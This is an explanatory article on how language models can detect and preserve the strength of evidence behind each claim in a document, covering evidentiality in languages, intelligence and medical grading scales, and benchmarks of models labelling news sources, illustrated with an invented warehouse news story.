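# Teaching language models to track how well each claim in a document is supported

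## What an evidential grade is

An evidential grade is a label for the kind and strength of support that a document gives one of its claims. A single page can contain both an official count and a salesman's estimate, and an attentive reader treats them differently. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize many documents and answer questions about them. Researchers in several fields have studied whether models detect differences in support and how to make models preserve those differences in what they write.

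The following news article is invented, and so are the companies in it. Numbers mark five of its claims.

> Warehouse owners are buying more machines and asking how many buildings they need. (1) Warehouse injuries fell 8% last year, the national statistics office reported on Tuesday. The office gave no reason for the fall. (2) Northfield, a delivery company, will close three warehouses, according to two people familiar with its plans. Northfield declined to comment. (3) Armature, which sells robots, says they cut picking errors by 40%. A picking error puts the wrong item in a customer's box. (4) Warehouse robotics is a $30 billion market. (5) Armature says a university trial confirmed its figure. Unions want a say in where the robots go, and talks with several employers begin next month.

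Suppose someone asks a model for a one-sentence summary and gets this:

> Warehouse injuries fell 8% last year, Northfield will close three warehouses, and robots cut picking errors by 40% in a market worth $30 billion.

Every figure matches the article and might be right. But the reader can no longer see that a government office counted the injuries, that the closures come from a leak Northfield has not confirmed, or that the 40% comes from the company selling the robots. A prospective buyer would probably want to know the source of the 40% more than the number itself.

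The market figure differs from the other claims because the article gave no source for it either, so the summary copies it faithfully. A careful reader of the article could still spot the missing source, since the neighbouring claims had theirs. Nobody would notice it in the summary, because none of the claims there have sources.

Real products do this too. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools about a collection of news stories, legal documents and academic papers on the proposed US ban of TikTok. One answer turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into a plain statement about the app's dangers. The researchers call this "attribution drift".

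### Claims, attributions, grades and hedges

A claim is a single statement about the world that could be true or false by itself. The last part of the summary, about robots cutting errors in a $30 billion market, makes two claims, which need separate grades. An attribution is the wording that identifies the source of a claim, such as "the national statistics office reported". Attributions can nest. The reader has only the seller Armature's account of what the university trial found, so mentioning the university adds less support than it seems to.

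In plain words, the evidential grades of the five claims are roughly these: an official count, two unnamed people with inside knowledge, a seller's own figure, no source, and a seller's account of somebody else's trial. Medicine has formal scales that reduce such descriptions to a few levels. A grade applies to a claim as it appears in a particular document. If the university published its trial, a later article that cited the results could give the same 40% figure much better support, even though the robots would be no different.

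A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "reportedly". Hedges are easy to confuse with attributions because writers often use them together. "Northfield may close three warehouses" has a hedge but no attribution, so the reader learns to doubt the claim but not why. "Two people familiar with its plans say Northfield will close three warehouses" attributes the claim without hedging it. "Reportedly" does a little of both, since it means that somebody made the claim but doesn't identify them.

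### Languages that make speakers mark how they know

A writer in English can delete "according to two people familiar with its plans" and still have a grammatical sentence. The grammar of some other languages requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying, which linguists call evidentiality. Aikhenvald (2004), in *Evidentiality*, examined the grammars of more than 500 languages and estimated that about a quarter of the world's languages have grammatical evidentials. The figure depends on what counts as a grammatical evidential. Narrog (2005), reviewing the book, argued that German qualifies, which Aikhenvald denies, and that Japanese deserves more than the marginal place the book gives it.

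Tariana, a language of north-west Amazonia, has five evidential markers, which are verb endings that show how the speaker knows something. Aikhenvald's *Evidentials* (2015) illustrates them with the example of an uncle frying chicken. A speaker who sees him frying it uses one ending, and a speaker who only smells it uses another. A third ending is for inferring it from the grease on his hands, and a fourth is for assuming it because he can afford chicken and looks as if he has had a nice meal. The fifth is for having been told by somebody else.

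An ending like that would have only partly fixed the summary. The Tariana ending for hearsay marks that someone told the speaker, but not who. A person who had read the warehouse article would presumably put it on all four claims, since they all came from that article, and the statistics office's claim would get the same marker as the robot seller's. Some languages do have a separate marker for reports that cite their source. A grade has to show how strong the backing is as well as what kind it is.

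Linguists disagree about whether evidentials carry any information about how strong the evidence is. Aikhenvald holds that marking a source implies nothing about how reliable the information is. Narrog objected that Aikhenvald's book asserts this without really supporting it, and later evidence from Turkish supports Narrog. Turkish speakers traditionally use the past-tense ending *-DI* for what they witnessed or will vouch for, and *-mIş* for what they inferred or heard. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water …" or "According to the lady next door, the water …". Both sentences report what someone else said, so only the trustworthiness of the source differs. Among answers that used one of the two endings, *-DI* made up 67.7% after trustworthy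 sources and 51.8% after doubtful ones.

Karakaş and Şimşek gave similar sentences to ten language models. When the models had to choose between the two endings, none picked the expected one more than 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when Gemma-3-27B filled the blank freely, its endings shifted in the same direction as people's. All ten models are small by 2026 standards, so this is weak evidence about the best current systems.

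English speakers can express all of these distinctions, but the grammar doesn't require them to. Kwon (2026) points out in *Explicit, Not Longer* that any system that shortens text can therefore delete the words that mark them more readily than it could delete obligatory markers.

### Truth, reputation and confidence

A well-backed claim can be wrong. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (*GDP Price Index*, 2026). Four weeks later it raised the estimate to 4.3% (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). A journalist who cited the bureau's 3.4% figure in early November had the best backing available, but the bureau soon revised it. Such revisions are routine. The bureau's figure for the first quarter of 2026 went from 2.0% to 1.6%, then to 2.1%, and by the end of September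 to 2.5%.

Real injury figures like the one in the invented article have a different weakness. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about workplace injuries, acknowledges in its *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*, last updated in 2020, that the survey misses some cases. Washington state found that the survey had captured only around 70% of the workers' compensation claims it should have included. The undercount doesn't affect a figure like "fell 8%" if the survey misses the same share of cases every year. But if employers report a smaller share each year, injuries could be rising while the official number falls.

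Weakly backed claims often turn out true. Two business school professors, Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura, studied 501 press rumours about company takeovers from 2000 to 2011. Talking Biz News reported that a public bid followed within a year in 167 cases, or a third. That probably understates how often the reporters had heard something real, because a rumour about real talks that later collapsed counts as a miss.

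In medicine, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) records grade and truth separately. Its collection has 45,134 clinical claims, of which 20,611 have a grade, and 396 have the highest grade but are labelled "false". Nearly all of these 396 concern once-standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned, and come from a list in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). Their grades were reconstructed from how strong the evidence appeared before the trial, so the exact count matters less than the existence of such claims. Across the graded claims, the two labels tend to agree (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), partly because most findings from a single trial automatically got the truth label "uncertain".

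Keeping the two apart lets a tester work out from the warehouse article alone what support the closure claim has, and mark a model's answer right or wrong without waiting to see whether Northfield closes anything.

Grade also differs from the reliability of the publication. All five warehouse claims appear in one article, so a score for the newspaper would treat them alike. Such a score is also a limited guide to whether a particular takeover rumour will come true. In Quartz's *how to tell if a merger rumor will come true*, the share of rumours that came true was 80% for Bloomberg, 38.6% for the *Wall Street Journal* and 19.2% for Reuters, though some of these percentages may rest on only a few rumours. Reuters is a highly respected news organisation, yet most of its takeover rumours in the sample came to nothing. The articles themselves contained useful hints, since rumours came true more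 often when the story mentioned a price or possible bidders, and when it avoided words like "possible" and "appears".

A careful newspaper can also accurately quote an interested party, meaning a source that gains if people believe the claim. In a 2025 case, the US consumer-protection regulator, the FTC, alleged that a company named Workado had promoted its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate when independent testing on general-purpose content put it at 53%. Workado settled. A newspaper that printed "Workado says its detector is 98% accurate" would have reported the company's claim correctly, but the newspaper's reputation would not have been evidence that the claim was true.

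A publication's reputation matters most when a claim cites no source, because readers then have nothing else to judge it by. This is normal in news. In *FactAppeal* (2025), a collection of labelled news text, statements with no stated source are nearly twice as common as statements with one. The grade for such a claim should still be "no source given", which leaves readers to decide how far they trust the publication.

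The third confusion is with the model's confidence, which is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A model asked by how much Armature says its robots cut picking errors should be almost certain that the answer is 40%. But it is only certain that it read the sentence correctly, and the 40% is still a seller's figure. A model reading a blurred scan of an official table might reasonably hesitate between 8% and 3%, even though the figure in the table has the strongest kind of backing. Kwon proposes a format for the notes that AI systems store, with separate fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date at which it held. The certainty field records the standing of the source, not the model's confidence. The date field would have helped with the growth figures.

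### How a model answers from supplied documents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next, given everything in its input so far. It can answer from documents only if they are in that input. A small collection can fit in its entirety. For example, Hagar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 300 of their TikTok documents at once, about 923,000 tokens.

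The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, it searches the index for the best-matching passages and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then answers using only those passages and what it learned in training. ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM worked this way in the same study.

Cutting a document into passages can remove context the model needs. If the search returns the passage about the university trial without the one that introduces Armature, nothing in the input shows that Armature sells robots, and "its figure" refers to a number that is also missing. Hagar and colleagues saw attributions disappear under both arrangements, so retrieval is not the only cause. Next-token prediction does not treat phrases like "according to" specially, so whether the model keeps them depends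 on its training and instructions.

Handling grades well takes four abilities, and a model can have some without the others. The first is recognising a grade, which means registering that the injury count and Armature's 40% have different backing, even if the output never shows the difference. The second is giving the right label when a user asks for it. The third is weighing claims by their grades when documents conflict. If an independent test found that the robots cut errors by 12%, the model should lean towards 12%. The fourth is passing the grade on to a reader who never asked about evidence. A model could correctly label the 40% as a seller's figure when asked, then state it as fact in a summary. A summary that passed the grades on might read: "Official figures show that warehouse injuries fell 8% last year; two unnamed people say Northfield will close three warehouses, and Armature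 claims that the robots it sells cut picking errors by 40%." This is longer than the flat version even though it leaves out the $30 billion, a reasonable omission because that number has no source.

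## Choosing a scale for grading claims

Grades in plain words, such as "a seller's own figure", are easy to read. But two people would word the same grade differently, and nobody could use such grades to sort thousands of claims or to mark a model's answers. Intelligence services, doctors and news agencies have all faced this problem already. None of their solutions fits the warehouse article without changes, but each has a part worth using.

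### The Admiralty code

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. A rater gives each incoming report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
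| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter reflects how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number reflects how likely this report is to be true, given everything else the rater knows. Raters are supposed to choose the two independently, so a trusted agent's improbable report could get A5, and a known liar's report could get E1 if other people confirm it.

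Raters seldom use such mixed codes. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise in which matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on) made up 87% of all ratings. B2 alone made up 74%, so an analyst learns very little from it. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer on about one letter in seven and about half the numbers, and a flow chart meant to simplify the job made no difference.

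Samet then asked 37 army captains what the codes meant to them. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent, and the rest expected a C source to come with a 3. The captains largely agreed on how to order the 25 combinations of A to E with 1 to 5 (the average correlation between two captains' orderings was 0.89, where 1 means the same order). But their estimates of the chance that a report marked only "fairly reliable" was true ran from 40% to 80%. Twenty-one of the 37 said a single scale should replace the two, and Samet suggested giving each report one number for its likelihood of being true.

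That conclusion seems too quick. The letter already records how often the source is right, so an A is a good reason to expect a true report, and it is odd to ask the rater to ignore it. The number scale also mixes reasons with verdicts, since "confirmed by other sources" is a reason to believe a report and "probably true" is a verdict on it. Samet noticed that this causes trouble when a few sources confirm one another's highly improbable story. Better-chosen axes might overlap less.

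There is also some evidence that a single number would lose information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts to rate information labelled with various codes. The analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but less trustworthy. A single ranking could not show both judgments. However, the difference in accuracy ratings was small, and 175 non-analysts showed a clear preference only on trustworthiness.

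The code has a more basic problem with the warehouse article, because a single article doesn't contain anyone's track record. A reader who had only the article would have to give an F to Armature and to the two people who talked about Northfield, and a 6 to most of what they said.

### GRADE

The most widely used scale in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers assign a level to all the evidence about one outcome, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and not to a single study or its authors. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. "This drug prevents at least one stroke per hundred patients" could therefore have a different level from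 "this drug prevents some strokes".

In Core GRADE, a pared-down version, reviewers start randomised trials at high and other studies of treatments at low, as *Core GRADE 4* (2025) explains. They then look for five reasons to go down, each worth one or two levels according to BMJ Best Practice:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- imprecision, usually because there were too few patients
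- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, where the patients or treatments differ from the ones in question
- publication bias, where unwelcome results never appeared in print

Reviewers should suspect publication bias when the evidence is a set of small studies funded by industry. They can raise the rating of evidence from well-run non-randomised studies if the effect is large.

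Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes many of these levels with its conclusions. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) could therefore copy them into a set of 284 test questions for models in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* Someone testing news summaries has no such ready-made labels.

The tester couldn't simply apply GRADE to the news either. If the university randomised its robot trial, the evidence would start at high, but the article contains nothing about how the university ran the trial or how many workers took part. An injury count isn't an estimate of a treatment's effect. The tester can still use GRADE's procedure of starting from a stated level and giving a named reason for every change of level, so that a reader who disagrees with the result can find the step that led to it.

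Putting different kinds of evidence on one scale can also hide the difference between good evidence against a claim and a lack of evidence about it. Tayebi Arasteh converted three medical grading systems to the same four levels. One came from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care. The task force gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, and an I when there is too little evidence to tell. Tayebi Arasteh mapped both to "very low". That grade is defensible for the claim "this service helps", which has little support in either case, but a patient would surely want to know which case applies.

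### Describing the source in words

News agencies mostly don't use levels. Their rules cover when a journalist may use an unnamed source and what the story must tell readers about that person. The Associated Press allows anonymous material only if it is information (not opinion or speculation), is vital to the story and is unavailable on the record. The source must also be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must know the source's identity and approve the use of the material, and the agency normally wants more than one such source. Its journalists must explain why the person asked for anonymity and can't describe the person merely as "a source". Reuters likewise wants unnamed sources to have direct knowledge or to represent an authority that has it.

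The warehouse article does poorly by those rules. "Two people familiar with its plans" could mean two directors who voted for the closures or two drivers who heard about them secondhand, and the reporter doesn't explain why they wouldn't give their names. An editor may have checked all this, but a model has only the published text, so it can't give the claim credit for checks the article doesn't mention.

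US intelligence analysts have more detailed instructions, in two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. They should also describe whatever affects the source's quality, such as its access to the facts, motives, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. When an analyst writes "according to", this description should appear in the text itself. An analyst citing Armature might describe it as "a robot maker describing its own product, with no account of how it measured the errors". However, ODNI has agencies remove the sourcing information from reports before releasing them to the public.

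Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), ties words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment, and may not put a likelihood and a "confidence level" in the same sentence. An analyst might write that Northfield will likely close three warehouses, then add in a second sentence that confidence is low because the judgment rests on two unnamed people. Someone who read only "likely" couldn't tell whether the estimate was based on years of company records or on a leak, since either could lead to an estimate of 70%.

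*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* argues that evaluations based on Directive 203 are at least fairly reliable and that training can substantially improve agreement between raters. Individual raters can be erratic even after training, but pooling scores from three or more raters makes the scores much more consistent. However, these raters judged whole reports, which is a different task from labeling a single sentence.

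### Five fields for each claim

Written descriptions keep what a single level throws away, but they are hard to compare. A workable compromise is to record a few separate fields for each claim, with a short list of permitted answers for each:

- **Source type:** an official body, a named person, an unnamed person, a company, a document or none.
- **Interest:** whether the source gains if people believe this claim.
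- **Directness:** whether the source measured, saw or decided the thing itself, or is passing on what someone else found.
- **Commitment:** whether the source states the claim flatly or hedges it. "Up to 40%" is a hedge, even though it contains an exact number, because a 5% cut would satisfy it.
- **Independent backing:** whether anything else in the document supports the claim without tracing back to the same source.

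Unlike the Admiralty letter, none of these requires a record of the source's past reports. Label sets for news, including *FactAppeal* and one from Santa Clara University, already mark some of this information. Storing the answers separately isn't difficult. *Admiralty Scale*, a file for software that handles intelligence reports, keeps the letter and the number as separate machine-readable tags.

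"Official body" in the first field describes the source and carries no score. Official sources can be wrong, as the undercount in the US injury survey shows, and officials can have interests too. If a labour minister announced that injuries had fallen because of the minister's own policy, a grader should enter "official body" under source type and "yes" under interest.

An interested party can still be a good source on some claims. Northfield decides whether its warehouses close, so a public announcement from Northfield would be much better evidence than two unnamed people. A denial would be worth less, since companies often have reasons to keep plans quiet. Armature is the best source on what its robots cost but a poor one on how well they work. The interest field therefore has to describe the source's stake in the particular claim. A ladder with one rung for "company" would put Northfield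 too low on its own closures or Armature too high on its 40% figure.

### Grading the warehouse article

The last column of the table reduces the fields to one level, using a simple rule modelled on GRADE. A claim with a stated source starts at high. It drops one level if the source has an interest in the claim, one if the source is unnamed, one if it is passing on someone else's finding, and one if the claim is hedged. Independent backing raises it one level. A claim with no stated source is rated very low.

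| Claim | Source type | Interest | Directness | Commitment | Independent backing | Single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Injuries fell 8% | Official body | None apparent | Its own count | Flat | None | High |
| 2. Northfield will close three warehouses | Two unnamed people | Unknown | "Familiar with its plans" | Flat | None shown | Moderate |
| 3. Robots cut picking errors by 40% | Company | Yes | Its own product, method not given | Flat | None | Moderate |
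| 4. Warehouse robotics is a $30 billion market | None | Unknown | Unknown | Flat | None | Very low |
| 5. A university trial confirmed the 40% | Company, citing a university | Yes | Second-hand | Flat | None | Low |

Every row has the same value in the commitment column. The article states the unsourced market figure as flatly as the official count, so a model that graded support by how certain the text sounds would grade both the same.

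The single level grades the strongest and weakest claims sensibly but does badly with those in the middle. The leak about Northfield and Armature's sales figure both come out as moderate, though a reader needs a different warning about each. The order of the claims also depends on how many levels to take off for an interest, which nobody can really settle. GRADE reviewers may go down two levels for a serious problem. If an interest lowered a claim by two levels here, Armature's 40% would fall to low, and its account of the university trial would fall to very low, alongside the market figure with no source.

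A model that received only the word "moderate" couldn't write "Armature, which sells the robots, says", because the level doesn't record who made the claim or what they sell. Anyone with the five fields, however, can compute a level, and can later change the rule for computing it without grading everything again. A single number is still useful for sorting claims or for training, so it makes sense to store the fields and compute the number when someone needs it.

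The price is that two graders have five chances to disagree about each claim. Some of those disagreements would be reasonable:

- **The injury count.** Statistics offices often compile such figures from employers' reports. A strict grader might therefore call the figure second-hand, and add that employers have an interest in reporting few injuries.
- **The closures.** One grader might say that the two people back each other up, which would lift the claim to high, level with the official count. Another would object that the article doesn't say whether they spoke separately, or whether one heard it from the other. Their motives are open to argument too, since unions and employers are about to start talks. Northfield's refusal to comment shouldn't count either way.
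- **The market figure.** A grader could enter the newspaper as the source, because the reporter makes the statement. "None" is better, because it keeps figures that the reporter gathered apart from figures that merely appeared in the story.

The university trial leaves less room for disagreement. Only Armature reports the trial, so the record has to list Armature first, as the source reporting it, and then the trial itself. The trial can't count as independent support for the 40% figure.

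BMJ Best Practice notes that two people using GRADE could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and values the system for making their reasoning visible. Separate fields do the same for news claims. If one grader rates the claim about the Northfield closures moderate and another rates it high, they can see that they differ only on whether two unnamed people count as one source or two. A tester could then accept either answer for that field and still mark a model wrong for calling the sources official.

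## Finding who stands behind each claim

A person who reads "Armature, which sells robots, says they cut picking errors by 40%" can fill in the five fields almost without thinking. A program has to get there through several smaller decisions:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Find the source of each claim, if the text gives one.
3. Work out how far each attribution reaches.
4. Untangle any nested attribution, where a claim comes through more than one source.
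5. Give each source a type.
6. Record how firmly the source commits to the claim.

A language model can attempt all six steps from one prompt, but an early mistake spoils the later steps. The warehouse article is easy to split into claims because each numbered sentence has one main claim. Suppose a sentence had instead read "Northfield, which lost money last year, will close three warehouses, according to two people familiar with its plans." That sentence makes two claims, and the two people may not be the source of the first, which could come from Northfield's published accounts.

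An attribution can also cover later sentences, because reporters often name a source once and then keep drawing on it. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, give the example of a story that cites the Brennan Center for Justice for a count of states considering new voting-rights proposals. The story then describes bills in Oregon, Tennessee and Texas without attribution, and Vincent, Shi and Fang treat the center as the likely source of those details too.

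"None" is still the safer entry for the $30 billion in the warehouse article, because by that point the article has moved on from Armature's product to the whole industry. By the reasoning above, the figure might be Armature's, since it comes shortly after the 40% claim and robot sellers often quote the size of their market. But a program that guessed "Armature" might be inventing an attribution.

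### Recording who commits to what

FactBank (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) is a collection of English news text labeled for how committed each source is to each event. *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection* (Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues, 2022) describes FactBank's entries as triples of source, event and label. The source is either the author or someone in the sentence who says or believes something, as shown by a verb such as "claim", "doubt" or "know". The label has a direction (it happened or it didn't) and a strength (certain, probable or possible). Another label, "uncommitted", applies, for example, when an author passes on a statement without vouching for it.

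Claim 5 was "Armature says a university trial confirmed its figure." In FactBank's manner, it becomes six entries:

| Source | Claim | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper | Armature says a trial confirmed the figure | Certain |
| The newspaper | A trial confirmed the figure | Uncommitted |
| Armature, according to the newspaper | A trial confirmed the figure | Certain |
| The newspaper | The robots cut picking errors by 40% | Uncommitted |
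| Armature, according to the newspaper | The robots cut picking errors by 40% | Certain |
| The university's researchers, according to Armature, according to the newspaper | The robots cut picking errors by 40% | Certain |

The table doesn't follow FactBank exactly. FactBank's labels apply to single words, such as "confirmed", and rely only on the sentence containing the word, so they would not use claim 3 to identify "its figure". The table also replaces the trial with researchers, whom the article doesn't mention, because a trial can't hold beliefs.

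The claim in the last row would interest a buyer most, but it has the weakest support. Only Armature says that the researchers are "certain". They may have written that the robots "may reduce some kinds of error", and a reader couldn't tell from the article. If a program kept the last row but shortened its source to "the university's researchers", it would present a seller's account of a trial as the trial's own result.

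Chains like this occur in real writing. Gupta and colleagues adapted an example from an American political book, whose author quotes the *Congressional Quarterly* speculating about what the Republican senator Mitch McConnell had said about Barack Obama. The author is certain that the magazine hinted at something, and the magazine presents McConnell's remark as probable. In the remark, McConnell is certain that Obama had not listened to Republican ideas. Four people or publications and three events make twelve pairs to label, though most are empty.

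None of these labels measures evidence. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels the speaker of "There are 700,000 pensioners in the State of Israel" as certain. The label would be the same whether the speaker had read the figure in a census or made it up. In the warehouse article, the newspaper is certain about the $30 billion market but uncommitted about the fall in injuries, because it attributes the fall to the statistics office. Ranking the claims by the newspaper's commitment alone would therefore put the unsourced market figure above the official injury count.

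This kind of labelling also takes skill. Gupta and colleagues tried to collect new labels from crowd workers, but these differed so much from the labels of FactBank's trained experts that the team went back to using FactBank alone.

### From quotations to sources

Other researchers started from quotations. In 2010 David Elson and Kathleen McKeown published a way to match quoted speech in fiction to its speakers, and by 2013 others were working on indirect quotations as well. A 2018 program called Quootstrap learned how attributions are typically worded by finding quotations that several news outlets had repeated. Spangher, Peng and colleagues warn in *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) that this method may favour people whom journalists quote often. Many outlets quote a president, but the two people who talked about Northfield may have spoken to only one reporter.

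Spangher and colleagues widened the task from quotations to all the information a reporter gathers. Their collection has about 28,000 attributions in 1,304 news articles, sorted into 16 channels, including court proceedings, published reports, social media posts and the reporter's own observation. A former journalist and an undergraduate labelled the data. They agreed well on which sentences had a source and who it was, with kappa scores above 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They agreed less on the type of quotation, with a kappa of only 0.45.

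Some sources in this collection never appear in the article. When a story mentioned that the Hong Kong stock market had been falling, the labellers recorded market prices as the source, because a journalist could easily look them up. They treated curfews similarly, since a curfew normally comes with a public order. A claim without an attribution can therefore still have good evidence that a knowledgeable reader could find. The $30 billion figure is different, because it depends on what somebody chose to count as warehouse robotics, and the article doesn't reveal who that was.

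Researchers usually score this kind of task with a number called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that the program found.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a program has to pick out the warehouse claims that have a stated source, which are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and it picks 1, 3 and 4. Two of its three picks are right, so its precision is 0.67. It found two of the four sourced claims, so its recall is 0.5. Its F1 is 0.57. A program that picked all five claims would get 0.89, so an F1 score means little unless you know how common the right answers are.

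Spangher and colleagues tested ways to find the sentences that had a source. A simple rule that looked for a speaking verb near a possible speaker scored 0.59, while a model that read the whole article scored 0.88. They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by training it further on labelled examples to name the source. The combined system was correct on 83% of all sentences, including those with no source. A larger version of GPT-3 without the extra training named the right source for only 59% of the sentences that had one. These models are old, and the collection will probably stay useful for longer than the scores.

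About half of the sentences in the collection have a source. In each article, the most-used source accounts for roughly a third of the sourced sentences, so a summary that omits one attribution can leave a large part of the story without its source.

### Sorting sources into types

In *FactAppeal*, Guy Mor-Lan and two colleagues labelled 3,226 separate sentences from English-language news published between 2020 and 2022. They marked which parts stated facts, whether each fact came with a source, and what type of source it was. Four of the seven source types have a direct connection to the events. These are active participants, witnesses, officials and direct evidence (such as a photograph). The other three are experts, expert documents and news reports. A source gets a null label if the text gives too little information to choose a type.

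Two people did the labelling. On the sentences they both labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 overall, 0.92 for experts and 0.73 for active participants, though the last score is based on only 21 words.

Of the sources that the sentences mention, 64% are named and about 35% are not. Documents and news reports are the largest group of unnamed sources, and even "a 2013 study" counts as unnamed, so the 35% doesn't measure how often newspapers rely on leaks. Most facts here are stated without a source. Spangher and colleagues found a higher share of sourced material, probably in part because they followed sources from sentence to sentence and counted those that a journalist could infer.

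Mor-Lan and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on part of the collection. The best was Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It reached a macro-F1 of 0.73, which is the plain average of its F1 scores on 18 labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Its scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.85 on facts with a source and 0.89 on facts without one, but averaged only 0.64 on the seven source types and 0.54 on active participants. Size seems to have mattered little within the range they tried, since a model with 125 million parameters reached 0.70 overall. They tried nothing larger than nine billion, and each result comes from a single run.

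*FactAppeal* doesn't link sources to claims, and this limitation matters more for grading than any of these scores. The careful summary of the warehouse article from earlier puts the official figures, the two unnamed people and Armature in one sentence. A perfect program trained on *FactAppeal* would mark three sources and three facts, but not which source went with which fact. The labels also stop at the end of the sentence, so the program would have no way to learn which company "the company said" refers to.

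### Testing large models on whole articles

The benchmark by Vincent and colleagues uses whole articles. Trained students found 645 sourced statements in 43 news stories. For each statement, they recorded the source's type, name and title, and the reporter's justification for including the source, such as "which studies the issue". The researchers then gave 13 models the same definitions and task.

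The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in two versions) and Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic; ChatGPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI; Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro from Google; Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta; and R1 and V3 from DeepSeek. All date from 2025 or earlier. Models improved so much during 2026 that the scores are a better guide to which parts of the task are hard than to how well a current model would do.

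| Model | Found the statement | Source type | Justification | Found it and got the type right (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 89% | 45% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 91% | 56% | 70% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 73% | 93% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% | 41% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 92% | 49% | 57% |

Across all 13 models, the scores for source type ran from 88% to 93%, but a model could only get the type right for statements it had found. An earlier version of the test, which Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, explicitly left missed statements out of the type score. If the new version does the same, multiplying the first two columns roughly estimates how often a model both found a statement and labelled its source type correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has one of the highest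 scores for source type but the lowest combined score in the table.

The mix of sources also inflates the models' scores. Named people make up 60% of the statements, so a program that always answered "named person" would be right 60% of the time. Only 17 of the 645 statements come from anonymous sources, so a model could mislabel all of them and lose less than three percentage points. A 90% score is therefore almost no evidence that a model would recognise the leak about Northfield. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and want more anonymous sources in later versions. In 2025 they had called these sources the most difficult type. When a story drew on a leaked document, their early prompts led the models to name a person quoted in the document as the source, instead of the person who leaked it.

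The prompts and articles also affect the scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% of source types right in the 2025 version and 92% in the 2026 version, which had more articles, a revised prompt and an extra category for unnamed individuals. Because both versions tested the same model, the ten-point gain isn't evidence that models improved.

Models rarely missed a statement with quotation marks or "according to", but they had more trouble with less standard wording. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed "Several of them said they were confused by the arrests", which cites an unnamed group without quoting it directly. A program that overlooks this kind of attribution will treat the claim as the newspaper's own.

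The justification, which is the text that explains a source's connection to the story, was the hardest part, and no model got more than 56% right. It may be several paragraphs away from the statement. Some of the missed text would be very useful for grading. One *New York Times* story attributed a complaint by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to an email the newspaper had viewed. That detail shows the reporter saw the words in writing, but all three models in the published example left it out.

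Some of the "errors" are debatable, however. A man named King talked about what voting meant to him, and the students chose a passage about when he would first be able to vote as the justification for quoting him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead described him as a former felon who had regained his voting rights. The researchers marked this as wrong, though most readers would probably accept it as a reason for quoting him. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is to say where a justification begins and ends.

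### Claims that come through several sources

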